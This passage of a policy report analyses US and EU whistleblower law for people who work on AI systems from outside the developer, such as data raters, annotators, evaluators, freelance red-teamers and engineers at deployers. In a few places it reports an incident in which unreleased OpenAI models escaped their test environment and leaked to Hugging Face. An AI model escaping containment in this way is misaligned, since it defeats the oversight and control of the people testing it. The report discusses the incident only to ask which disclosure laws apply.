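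It is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report any of this. Constantin noted that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased model, which OpenAI used only internally. In California, the breach would probably be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that this happened within a test. If the escape in May qualified, a report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the models reached Hugging Face. But the report would have gone to the state's emergency office, and the law lists only public bodies as recipients with whom the state may share it.

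## US laws that protect suppliers' employees in other industries

An engineer or a rater can lose their job for reporting a safety concern, even if the report reaches its intended recipient. The United States has no general law that bars private companies from retaliating in this way. Congress has instead protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. In finance, government contracting, nuclear power and car making, it extended some protection to people who work for one company and notice a problem at another. Drafters of AI bills have since borrowed from these laws.

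### How a retaliation claim works

Like most of these laws, Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud, protects workers only if both the content and the recipient of their report qualify. The report must concern certain kinds of fraud or breaches of financial regulators' rules, and it must go to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Workers who reasonably believe that the fraud occurred are protected even if they are mistaken.

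The employer must also have known about the report and penalised the worker, for example by dismissing, demoting, suspending or threatening them. The worker has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in that decision, but not that it was the main one. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the worker doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

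Once the worker has shown this, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This could help data workers, because the employer usually holds the records. For example, a vendor that suspended a rater two days after a safety report would need strong evidence of another reason. If the vendor had deleted the rater's appraisals, the missing records would count against it.

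A worker who wins under section 806 can get their job back with the same seniority, and can recover legal costs and lost pay with interest. The Labor Department investigates first, and the worker can go to federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days. Neither the department nor the court orders anyone to fix the problem the worker reported.

### Lawson and the fund with no employees

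Section 806 forbids a public company or its contractor from retaliating against "an employee". The wording left unclear whether the contractor's own employees were protected. The Supreme Court considered the question in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2014).

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for FMR, a group of private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson, a finance director, complained about accounting methods that she believed overstated the funds' costs, and alleged that her employer then drove her out. Zang alleged that his employer fired him for pointing out inaccuracies in a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The funds were public companies, but like most mutual funds they had no employees. When Lawson and Zang sued, FMR argued that section 806 protected only the employees of public companies.

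The court ruled against FMR by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a ban on dismissals by contractors most naturally refers to the contractor's own staff, since a contractor can't normally dismiss anyone else's. It added that remedies such as reinstatement only make sense if the whistleblower worked for the company that retaliated. Congress had passed the law after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, had retaliated against employees who tried to report misconduct. FMR's reading would have left such employees unprotected and excluded almost the whole mutual fund industry. The majority also pointed to an aviation safety law from 2000 with nearly the same wording, which already covered the employees of airlines' contractors.

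The three dissenters feared that the ruling had no clear limit. In one of their examples, described by SCOTUSblog, a babysitter for a Walmart employee could sue in federal court after voicing concern that the family's teenager had committed online fraud and then losing the job. In another, quoted by JD Supra, an employee of a small firm that cleans a Starbucks could sue if demoted for reporting a false invoice from a different client. The majority replied that the Labor Department had protected contractors' employees for almost a decade, and that FMR couldn't name one such claim unrelated to shareholder fraud. But it left the outer limits for later cases.

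Lower courts have since set some limits on section 806. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed a claim by a man who had reported his employer for overbilling its client, the drug company Merck. Merck was a public company, but it was the alleged victim of the fraud rather than the perpetrator. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), a federal appeals court held that section 806 does not apply to employment abroad.

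Both limits matter for data work. A US rater who told Alphabet that a vendor was passing off guesses as careful ratings would be in much the same position as Gibney. The rater would have a better claim if the report were that Alphabet itself was deceiving investors about a model's safety, but raters seldom know what a client tells its investors. *Garvey* would probably exclude annotators in Nairobi, whatever they reported.

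Evaluators' employees might not qualify either. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that evaluators often test models under a partnership, not a paid contract. A developer could then argue that the evaluator isn't its contractor.

Congress had already widened section 806 once before *Lawson*. According to Gitau and colleagues, the senators who wrote the section complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. In 2010 Congress added employees of public companies' subsidiaries. The dismissals show that a law can exist for years and still do little for people who work one company away from its main target, though the figure doesn't show how many of the dismissed claims were otherwise sound.

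### Workers on federal contracts

For people who work on AI sold to the government, section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code is more useful than Sarbanes-Oxley. The section, *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report waste, mismanagement or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A false medical answer from an AI system could qualify as such a danger even if nobody had broken a law.

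The SBA, the US agency for small businesses, lists the permitted recipients of employees' reports, including members of Congress, courts, the officials who manage the contract, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. Managers at the contractor also qualify if their job includes investigating misconduct, but journalists do not. A similar law covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

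Ed Stackhouse's letter to a Senate hearing shows how heavily protection depends on the contract. Congress was a permitted recipient, and he was describing a danger to the public. But he rated a consumer chatbot, so he would first have had to show that Appen counted as a federal contractor or subcontractor. He might also have had to link the danger to federal work. The statute doesn't clearly require this, but Representative Burlison described the danger as "related to a contract or grant" when he presented a bill to widen the law (Congressional Record, 2026).

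The Senate passed its version of the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026, S. 4631, on 21 May, and the House passed H.R. 5578 on 20 July. Both bills would protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a federal contract, and both would stop employers from using arbitration clauses to keep retaliation claims out of court. They would also end the defence that a federal official directed the contractor to retaliate.

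The House and Senate bills differ mainly in how they treat intelligence agencies' contractors, whom current law largely exempts. The Senate text, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), deletes the exemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) keeps it, and FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* also reports that the House version doesn't cover these contractors. The advocacy group National Whistleblower Center (2026) says in *House Passes Strong Whistleblower Protections for Government Contractors* that both bills would end the exemption, but the House text contradicts this. A vendor's employee who labels satellite images for an intelligence agency could therefore gain protection under the Senate text but not under the House's.

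On 30 November the House took up the Senate's bill. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) listed it "as amended", under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill won a voice vote, but the member who had moved it objected that too few members were present, which postponed the decision, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If the House passes an amended bill, the Senate must approve the changes before it can go to the president. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Neither chamber's earlier text delayed the start, so under that wording the new protections would apply from the day the president signed the bill.

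Even then, the law would not cover many people who shape a government chatbot. An evaluator's employee would probably be covered if the developer had hired the evaluator for the federal contract. A labelling firm that rated answers for the general model a year before any agency bought it would have a much weaker claim to be a subcontractor. Neither text expressly covers workers abroad, so a court would probably apply the usual presumption that US laws apply only within the United States.

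The bill might give freelancers and small suppliers more protection, because its definition of a "protected individual" includes contractors and subcontractors as well as their employees. A freelance red-teamer on a federal project might qualify as a subcontractor, and so might a labelling firm. If the firm did qualify, a developer that dropped it for warning an agency about bad data could be breaking the law. It's unclear how courts would apply this to firms, since dismissal, demotion and reinstatement happen to people.

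There is little evidence on how well the existing law works. Burlison told the House that, according to the US housing department's inspector general, weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. This is a supporter's summary of a finding at one department, and it doesn't show how many more people would report under the new rules.

### The nuclear supplier's duty to report defects

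In the nuclear power industry, Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of plant operators and of their contractors and subcontractors when they report breaches of nuclear safety law. The Labor Department handles workers' retaliation claims. Separately, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, can fine a contractor that retaliates. It can also take action against the plant operator, which gives operators a reason to care how their suppliers treat people who raise concerns.

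Companies' duty to report defects comes from NRC rules known as 10 CFR Part 21. The rules apply to suppliers of "basic components", the parts and associated services on which a plant's safety depends, including some design and testing work. A supplier that finds a departure from the technical requirements in its contract must evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, a director or responsible officer must notify the NRC within two days of learning of the defect and follow up in writing within 30 days. Officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC face civil penalties.

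Some suppliers can't tell how serious a fault is because they don't know how the customer uses the part. Part 21 requires such a supplier to inform its customers within five working days of deciding that it can't evaluate the fault, so that they can evaluate it themselves. Purchase documents must also state that Part 21 applies, which works as a flow-down clause. Under a similar rule, a labelling firm would have to tell the developer that its raters had been guessing, even if it didn't know how the guesses had affected the model. Because the firm would be legally required to give the warning, it would no longer depend on a rater being willing to risk their job.

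The rule would be harder to apply to AI. An inspector can measure whether a valve withstands its specified pressure. A labelling contract might set an accuracy target, but if the developer never specified how long a rater should spend checking a medical answer, the vendor could say it had delivered what the contract required.

Part 21 hasn't worked perfectly for nuclear plants either. The NRC's inspector general found in 2011 that the reporting rules were confusing and that some plant operators had not reported manufacturing defects.

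### Awards for reporting vehicle defects

A 2012 law protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from retaliation for reporting safety defects. In 2015 Congress added a financial reward: if a report leads the government to collect more than $1 million in penalties, the person who reported can receive 10% to 30% of the money. Contractors can also receive awards, although the 2012 ban on retaliation mentions only employees. Someone whose company has an internal channel that protects against retaliation must normally use it first, unless they reasonably expect retaliation.

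The best-known award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In 2016 he told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, that Hyundai was not dealing properly with engines that could fail. Hyundai fired him that year. In 2020 the US arms of Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of up to $210 million over how they handled engine recalls, including $81 million up front. In 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million.

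Kim's case shows that a US regulator can use and reward information from a worker abroad, which is more than *Garvey* offers an annotator in Nairobi. But Kim worked for the manufacturer and could describe its internal decisions. A worker at a parts supplier might see only a faulty component and would find it harder to prove that the manufacturer knew. Kim also waited about five years for the money, longer than most data workers could manage without an income.

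### Whose retaliation counts

| | Finance | Federal contracts | Nuclear power | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are suppliers' employees covered? | Yes, if the client is a public company | Yes, if the supplier is a federal contractor or subcontractor | Yes | Yes, at parts suppliers and dealers |
| Are freelancers covered? | Generally not | Only those on personal services contracts; possibly more under the 2026 bill | Not expressly | For awards, but not expressly against retaliation |
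| Whose retaliation is forbidden? | Mainly the worker's own employer | The contractor or subcontractor | The employer; the NRC can also hold the plant operator responsible | The manufacturer, supplier or dealer that employs the worker |
| Who can act on the report? | SEC | Inspector general and the agency buying the product | NRC | NHTSA |

The regulators differ in what they can do about a danger. The NRC can shut down a reactor and NHTSA can order a recall, so a supplier's worker in either industry can report to a regulator with power over the finished product. The SEC can punish a developer for misleading investors, but that wouldn't correct a chatbot's medical advice. An agency that buys a faulty model can stop using it, but that doesn't stop the developer's other customers from using it.

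All four laws mainly address retaliation by a worker's own employer. If Google asked a vendor to take a rater off its project, the rater could bring a claim against the vendor under section 806, provided the rater had reported a kind of fraud that the section covers. A claim against Google would be harder, because the reasoning in *Lawson* depends on the whistleblower working for the company that retaliates. If Google instead ended the vendor's whole contract, as it did with Appen, hundreds of people who had reported nothing would lose their work, and none of these laws clearly gives them a claim. An award like Kim's could support the whistleblower through the loss of a job, but it would not help those colleagues.

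## AI whistleblower legislation in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has whistleblower rules for AI developers that protect some people who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. Most US whistleblower laws don't do this. But the rules cover only the developer's own employees. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill still before Congress, would reach much further down the supply chain. Its main gap is in protecting a supplier's workers who report directly to the developer, which might be the kind of report they most want to make.

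### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

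It is unclear which employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of a model's weights, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees between these extremes have to guess whether they are protected before making a report.

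The danger must also meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave wrong doses to hundreds of patients over a year would not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI calls the 50-death threshold unprecedented and points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall below it. Few employees could estimate the death toll of a failure that hasn't happened yet, so some may stay quiet.

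Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. Each month, the developer must update the reporter on the investigation and any actions taken in response. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report (Tech Policy Press, *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). Freelance red-teamers would find these rules just as useful, but developers don't have to open the channel to them. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both the revenue and computing thresholds in January 2026, though others probably have since.

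Developers must tell employees about these rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists workplace notices, information for new hires and a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge. Developers do not give these notices to a data vendor's staff.

The attorney general may be unable to do much with a report when nobody has broken a law, because the office has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. The state's fine for retaliation is also small, at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 roughly every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat, because the developer faces the same demanding burden of proof as under section 806,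 and the California Legislature's *SB 53* lets courts award attorney's fees to employees who win.

### How contractors dropped out of the bill

SB 53 originally covered many more people. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces an earlier version that counted some contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they helped to assess, manage or address catastrophic risk. That version explicitly included freelancers and people employed by a "labor contractor", a firm that supplies workers for a client's usual business. The freelance red-teamer would have qualified if the tests concerned catastrophic risks. A vendor's employee who rated a model's answers about nerve agents might also have qualified, but one who checked ordinary medical advice would not have.

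That version would also have barred developers from using contracts to silence suppliers that worked on catastrophic risk, or those suppliers' employees. Both could have reported concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. For example, an evaluator's employee could have reported a misleading safety claim despite the developer's confidentiality terms. But the clause did not mention retaliation, so the developer might still have refused to give the evaluator its next model.

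By 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had listed the removal of contractors from the whistleblower rules among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The committee said this would leave outside red-teamers and auditors without protection under those rules. Legislators had also dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied industry groups had suggested a smaller change. They objected to calling contractors "employees" because this could cause disputes over their legal status, and proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The final law instead uses the term "covered employee", which excludes contractors.

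### General whistleblower law in California and New York

California also has a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report suspected lawbreaking to a public agency or to certain people at work. SB 53 expanded what employees can report under this law by giving developers new legal duties. For example, a frontier developer breaks the law if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident. Section 1102.5 protects any of its employees who report such violations, even if safety isn't part of their job.

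The general law may also help some people outside the developer. According to the Assembly committee's summary, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of the law, but the summary doesn't require the violator to be the employer. If an evaluator fired an employee in California for telling the attorney general that a developer's safety claim was misleading, the employee might therefore have a case against the evaluator. The clinics' engineer might also have a case against their employer if fired for reporting that a developer had concealed an incident. Neither would have an obvious claim against the developer.

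New York's general law is broader, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. Significant harm to one person can be enough. A freelance red-teamer in New York who found that a dangerous answer about drug doses had survived a fix could therefore have a claim if the developer retaliated. The same person in California would probably have none, because they are not an employee and the dangerous answer may not be illegal. A contractor in California who worked full-time for one developer for a long period could argue in court that they were really an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also treats New York as the exception among the states.

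### Who and what the federal bill covers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792. MeriTalk reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu would lead the House version, now H.R. 3460.

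The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost any person or company that pays someone for work. A labelling firm, an evaluator and a chain of clinics would all count, because the company doesn't have to be large or develop AI. If OpenAI pays a red-teamer directly, OpenAI is the employer, but if a freelancer works through a platform that pays them, the platform is the employer.

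People could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths required.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates how SB 53 and the federal bill differ. If an OpenAI employee had objected in late May 2026, when the company saw models escaping their test environment and let the evaluation continue, SB 53 would have required the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the models posed a catastrophic risk, whereas under the federal bill they could have cited the decision to continue as a failure to respond to a danger.

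The definition doesn't specify who must have failed to respond. The clinics' engineer could therefore tell a regulator that the developer had ignored reports of wrong doses, and the clinics could not lawfully dismiss the engineer for it. The bill probably covers the chatbot, since its broader definition of AI also includes machine-learning techniques. The clinics might argue otherwise, because another definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

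The words "failure to appropriately respond" create another problem. Gitau and colleagues argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while an employer could point to any response. If the clinics had added a filter that blocked doses, they could call that appropriate. A rater who reported a danger immediately might not be protected, because nobody would have had time to respond. Gitau and colleagues would delete the words and protect any report of a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase that courts have interpreted for three decades in federal employee cases.

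Retaliation claims would go through the Labor Department and the federal courts, as they do under section 806. Workers who win would get their jobs back, along with damages and twice their lost pay. For a full-time rater on Stackhouse's $14.50 an hour, a year's lost pay is about $30,000, so the employer would owe about $60,000. A freelancer with no guaranteed hours might struggle to prove that the company owed them any pay.

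### The gap between supplier and developer

The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. It protects internal reports only if they go to a supervisor at the worker's own employer, or to someone else there who could investigate or address the problem.

Suppose a rater employed by a data vendor sees Google's model give a dangerous answer. Under the bill, the vendor could not punish the rater for telling a senator or the vendor's own managers. But the bill doesn't expressly protect an email to Google's safety team, whose members work for neither the vendor nor a public body. The vendor might lawfully dismiss the rater for sending that email. Its NDA could also still forbid the email, because the bill only prevents contracts from waiving the rights it creates, and those don't include reporting to another company.

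The bill would also have covered Shane Jones's reports unevenly. It would have protected him from retaliation by Microsoft for his letters to senators, the FTC and Microsoft's board, if they described a danger the bill covers. It would not clearly have protected him for his report to OpenAI, although his managers had told him to make it. Stackhouse would have had a good claim against Appen if his letter to the Senate hearing described a specific enough danger.

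A worker could send the same report to the developer and a regulator on the same day. If the vendor then dismissed them, and they showed that the report to the regulator contributed to the dismissal, the vendor would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them for the report to the developer alone. But few raters would know to do this, and one who only wants Google to correct an answer may not want to involve the government.

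Google could also punish the rater by asking the vendor to take them off the project. The bill bars any employer from "directly or indirectly" discharging, suspending, blacklisting or otherwise discriminating against a covered individual. The rater's lawyer could argue that Google is an employer because it pays its own staff, and that it indirectly discharged the rater, who is a covered individual. The bill also requires the Labor Department to notify "each person named in the complaint, including the employer", which suggests that a complaint could name companies besides the rater's employer.

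Google could reply that the bill defines an employer by whom it pays, and that it doesn't pay this rater. The bill provides for lawsuits "against the employer", and a company can't reinstate someone it never employed. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning about remedies in *Lawson*. On this narrower reading, "indirectly" means only that employers can't avoid the law by acting through someone else, such as a staffing agency. These arguments make the narrower reading somewhat more likely, though the wording allows either.

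The bill doesn't mention workers abroad, so the usual presumption against applying US laws outside the country would probably exclude them. The annotator in Nairobi could write to Congress, but would have no claim if the outsourcing firm dismissed them for it. If Congress expressly extended the bill to workers abroad, a US court might still struggle to make a Kenyan firm reinstate someone. The court could more easily enforce a judgment against a US developer that had pressed the firm to dismiss the annotator, so a broad reading of "indirectly" would be especially valuable.

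| Person | SB 53 | Federal bill: report to Congress or a regulator | Federal bill: report straight to the developer | Federal bill: retaliation by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher at the developer | Yes, for catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Forbidden |
| Freelance red-teamer paid by the developer | No | Protected | Protected | Forbidden |
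| Evaluator's employee | No, but California's general law may protect reports of lawbreaking | Protected against the evaluator | Not expressly protected | Unclear |
| Annotator in Nairobi | No | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not forbidden |
| Engineer at a deployer | No, but California's general law may protect reports of lawbreaking | Protected against the deployer | Not expressly protected | Unclear |

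The table assumes that the report concerns a danger the law covers and that everyone except the annotator works in the United States. For SB 53, it also assumes that California law governs the person's employment.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

In July 2026, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) proposed changes to the bill, written mainly with evaluators in mind. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone given access by an employer, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also widen the meaning of "employer" in the ban on retaliation to include any entity that can influence, through a written contract, a person's paid or unpaid work for the developer.

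These changes would solve most of the evaluator's problem. An evaluator's employee could bring a claim against the developer as well as their employer. One suggested wording would also count organisations as covered persons, so an evaluator that lost access to a model after making a report might have a claim of its own.

The proposal would also help some unpaid testers. Sayidali and colleagues note that the current bills leave out academics and invited red-teamers whom the developer doesn't pay, even though the developer can suspend their accounts if they find something inconvenient. The proposal would probably cover an invited tester of an unreleased model, but it would not cover a researcher who probed a public chatbot, because anyone can use that system.

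The effect on annotators depends on the task. A rater who compares answers from an unreleased model has access to a non-public system, usually under a written contract or a platform's terms, while an annotator who draws boxes around pedestrians has access only to photographs. The labelling instructions might count as safety information, but an annotator who doesn't know what the system is for would find that hard to argue.

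Annotators who work in the United States already count as employees or contractors of the firm that pays them, so they would gain more from the proposal's broader definition of "employer". Under that definition, Google could not have a rater removed for making a protected report if its contract with the vendor lets it influence the raters' work. A developer might still argue that its contract with the first vendor doesn't give it influence over a subcontractor's staff. The proposal also has no rule for workers abroad.

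The proposal would do little for deployers' staff. The clinics rent a model that any customer can use, so their engineer doesn't have special access to a non-public system, except perhaps when testing a preview version. The engineer also doesn't work for the developer. The clinics still could not punish the engineer for making a protected report, but the engineer would have no clear claim if the developer responded by cutting off the clinics' access.

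Gitau and colleagues don't expressly add the developer to the list of permitted recipients, though their wider definition of "employer" might have that effect, depending on how Congress drafted it. A simpler solution would be to borrow from the July 2025 version of SB 53, which included the developer among those to whom a supplier's employee could report a concern. That wording would also help the clinics' engineer if Congress applied it to people at any company.

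Another proposed amendment would bar employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the current bills help whistleblowers fight an NDA after they speak, but do nothing for people still deciding whether to speak. A March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. In finance, the SEC can penalise a company merely for imposing such an agreement, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI could make US vendors rewrite their NDAs, so that raters without lawyers would no longer have to work out which clauses were void.

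Gitau and colleagues would also presume that any penalty within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. This could help a freelancer who stopped receiving tasks. They propose fining organisations up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, 500 times California's.

### The case for narrower coverage

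Limiting protection to a small group may produce better reports. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents are likely to be best placed to judge a risk. A public office with few AI experts could otherwise waste time on reports about faults that the developer has already fixed. For example, a rater sees one answer at a time and often can't tell whether anyone is working on the problem.

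However, this argument supports choosing people by what they know rather than by who employs them. Someone who tested a model for an evaluator may understand its dangers better than most of the developer's staff. The July 2025 version of SB 53 accounted for this by covering contractors only if their work concerned catastrophic risk. The final law keeps that condition on a person's role but also requires them to be an employee, which does not improve the reports.

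Industry groups also worried about trade secrets. In the letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July, they warned that people could abuse the whistleblower rules in ways that harmed a developer's intellectual property or reputation. They thought even the limited class of people the bill covered could include everyone who worked on testing or on trust and safety. Contractors may add to the risk because many work for several developers. But the final law protects only reports made within the company or to public authorities, and it exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from California's public-records law. The objection applies more strongly to another proposal by Gitau and colleagues, which would protect public disclosure when other channels had failed or a serious danger was imminent.

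The cost of lawsuits is a better reason for caution about data workers. A vendor with tens of thousands of freelancers suspends accounts routinely, and any suspended worker who had once reported a bad answer could claim retaliation. To defend itself, the vendor would need a record of why it suspended each person. The vendor would probably pass the cost on to developers, but a small evaluator might struggle to pay for even one case. *Lawson* prompted a similar fear, though experience up to then had not supported it. That experience is reassuring but not conclusive, because data platforms hire and drop people more often than fund managers do.

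Unclear definitions could add to the cost. In September, the trade groups complained that "specific and substantial danger" was open to interpretation, especially in research, where experts dispute what is risky. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used a nearly identical phrase for decades. The trade groups also argued that existing law was enough. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting people who report dangers to public health or safety, but section 806 of the act doesn't do this. California's general whistleblower law was a better example, but it doesn't cover contractors or dangers that are legal.

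### Where the federal proposals stand

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in May 2025. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792* (2026), showed no further action as of 5 June. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, reports that 22 groups had written to the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. Like the contractor bill, S. 1792 will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends.

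In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to bypass the committee by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They describe the coverage of contractors as an improvement, although the 2025 bill already included independent contractors. They say the amendment still leaves out people the company doesn't pay.

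Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have proposed the much larger *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was a discussion draft in June. Section 113 would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but Sayidali and colleagues write that it, too, covers only paid workers. The draft would also license independent organisations to audit frontier developers. The auditors' staff would need protection from both their employer and the developer, much as evaluators' employees do now.

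The draft's definition of catastrophic risk uses SB 53's thresholds but drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If the draft's section on the "federalization" of state laws about AI model development overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules, employees in California could lose their right to monthly replies to their reports unless the federal law included an equivalent.

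## The European Union's rules for contractors' and suppliers' workers

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a general whistleblower law, and it expressly protects people who work for suppliers. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, applies to private and public employers in every industry. Since 2 August 2026, it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But it covers only reports about breaches of certain EU laws, and many safety concerns do not involve such a breach. An annotator in Nairobi would also struggle to find a court that would apply the Directive.

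A directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. A rater in Ireland who suffers retaliation would therefore sue under Irish law, which may give more protection than the Directive requires.

### Reporting on another company

Article 4 of the Directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed people, volunteers, former workers and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". This includes freelance red-teamers, who are self-employed, and annotators at labelling firms, who work under a supplier.

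Under article 5, the breach can be at the reporter's own organisation or at another one they deal with through their work. An evaluator's employee can therefore report on the developer whose model they test, and the clinics' engineer can report on the company whose model the clinics rent. An annotator who doesn't know the client's name may find it harder to show a connection with the client, although labelling its data every day should be enough. In the United States, only the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lawson* established that section 806 protected contractors' employees at all.

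Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it, but they don't have to be right. A reasonable suspicion is enough, though an unsubstantiated rumour is not.

### Reporting inside a company

A company with at least 50 workers must give them an internal reporting channel. It must acknowledge a report within seven days and have an impartial person or department follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the person who made the report what it has done or plans to do, and why. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns. But an outsourcing firm could meet the EU deadline by replying that only its client can change the model.

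Article 8 lets a company open its channel to freelancers and suppliers' workers but doesn't require it to. This choice affects who is protected, because the Directive covers only reports through internal channels, reports to authorities and, under certain conditions, public disclosures. A supplier's rater has a good claim to protection when using a developer's channel that is open to suppliers' workers. But if the channel is only for the developer's own staff, the rater's email to the developer's safety team may not count as an internal report, and it isn't a report to an authority either. The US federal bill has a similar gap, but in the EU a developer can close it by choosing to open its channel.

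The engineer's position is less certain, because article 8 doesn't list customers' staff among the outsiders who may use the channel. This omission fits badly with the Directive's preamble, in which the European Union states that information should quickly reach the people closest to the problem who can fix it. For a flaw in a model, those people usually work for the developer.

### Authorities and the press

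Workers can report directly to an authority without reporting internally first. The authority must also acknowledge the report within seven days, give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, and later tell the worker the outcome of any investigation. An authority that can't deal with a report must pass it to one that can and tell the worker it has done so. This would help a rater who doesn't know whether a chatbot's false medical advice is a matter for an AI regulator or a medical-device agency. Workers who report to EU bodies have the same protection.

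Article 15 protects people who go public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action by its deadline. It also protects people who go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

The Sama annotators who described footage from Meta's glasses to Swedish newspapers could have relied on these rules if they had worked in the EU, because the Directive covers breaches of data protection law. Unless they had already reported to an authority, they would have needed one of the exceptions for going directly to the press. They could have argued that the people in the footage faced irreversible harm, but they would not have known whether a court agreed until after they had spoken out.

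### Retaliation against the worker or the supplier

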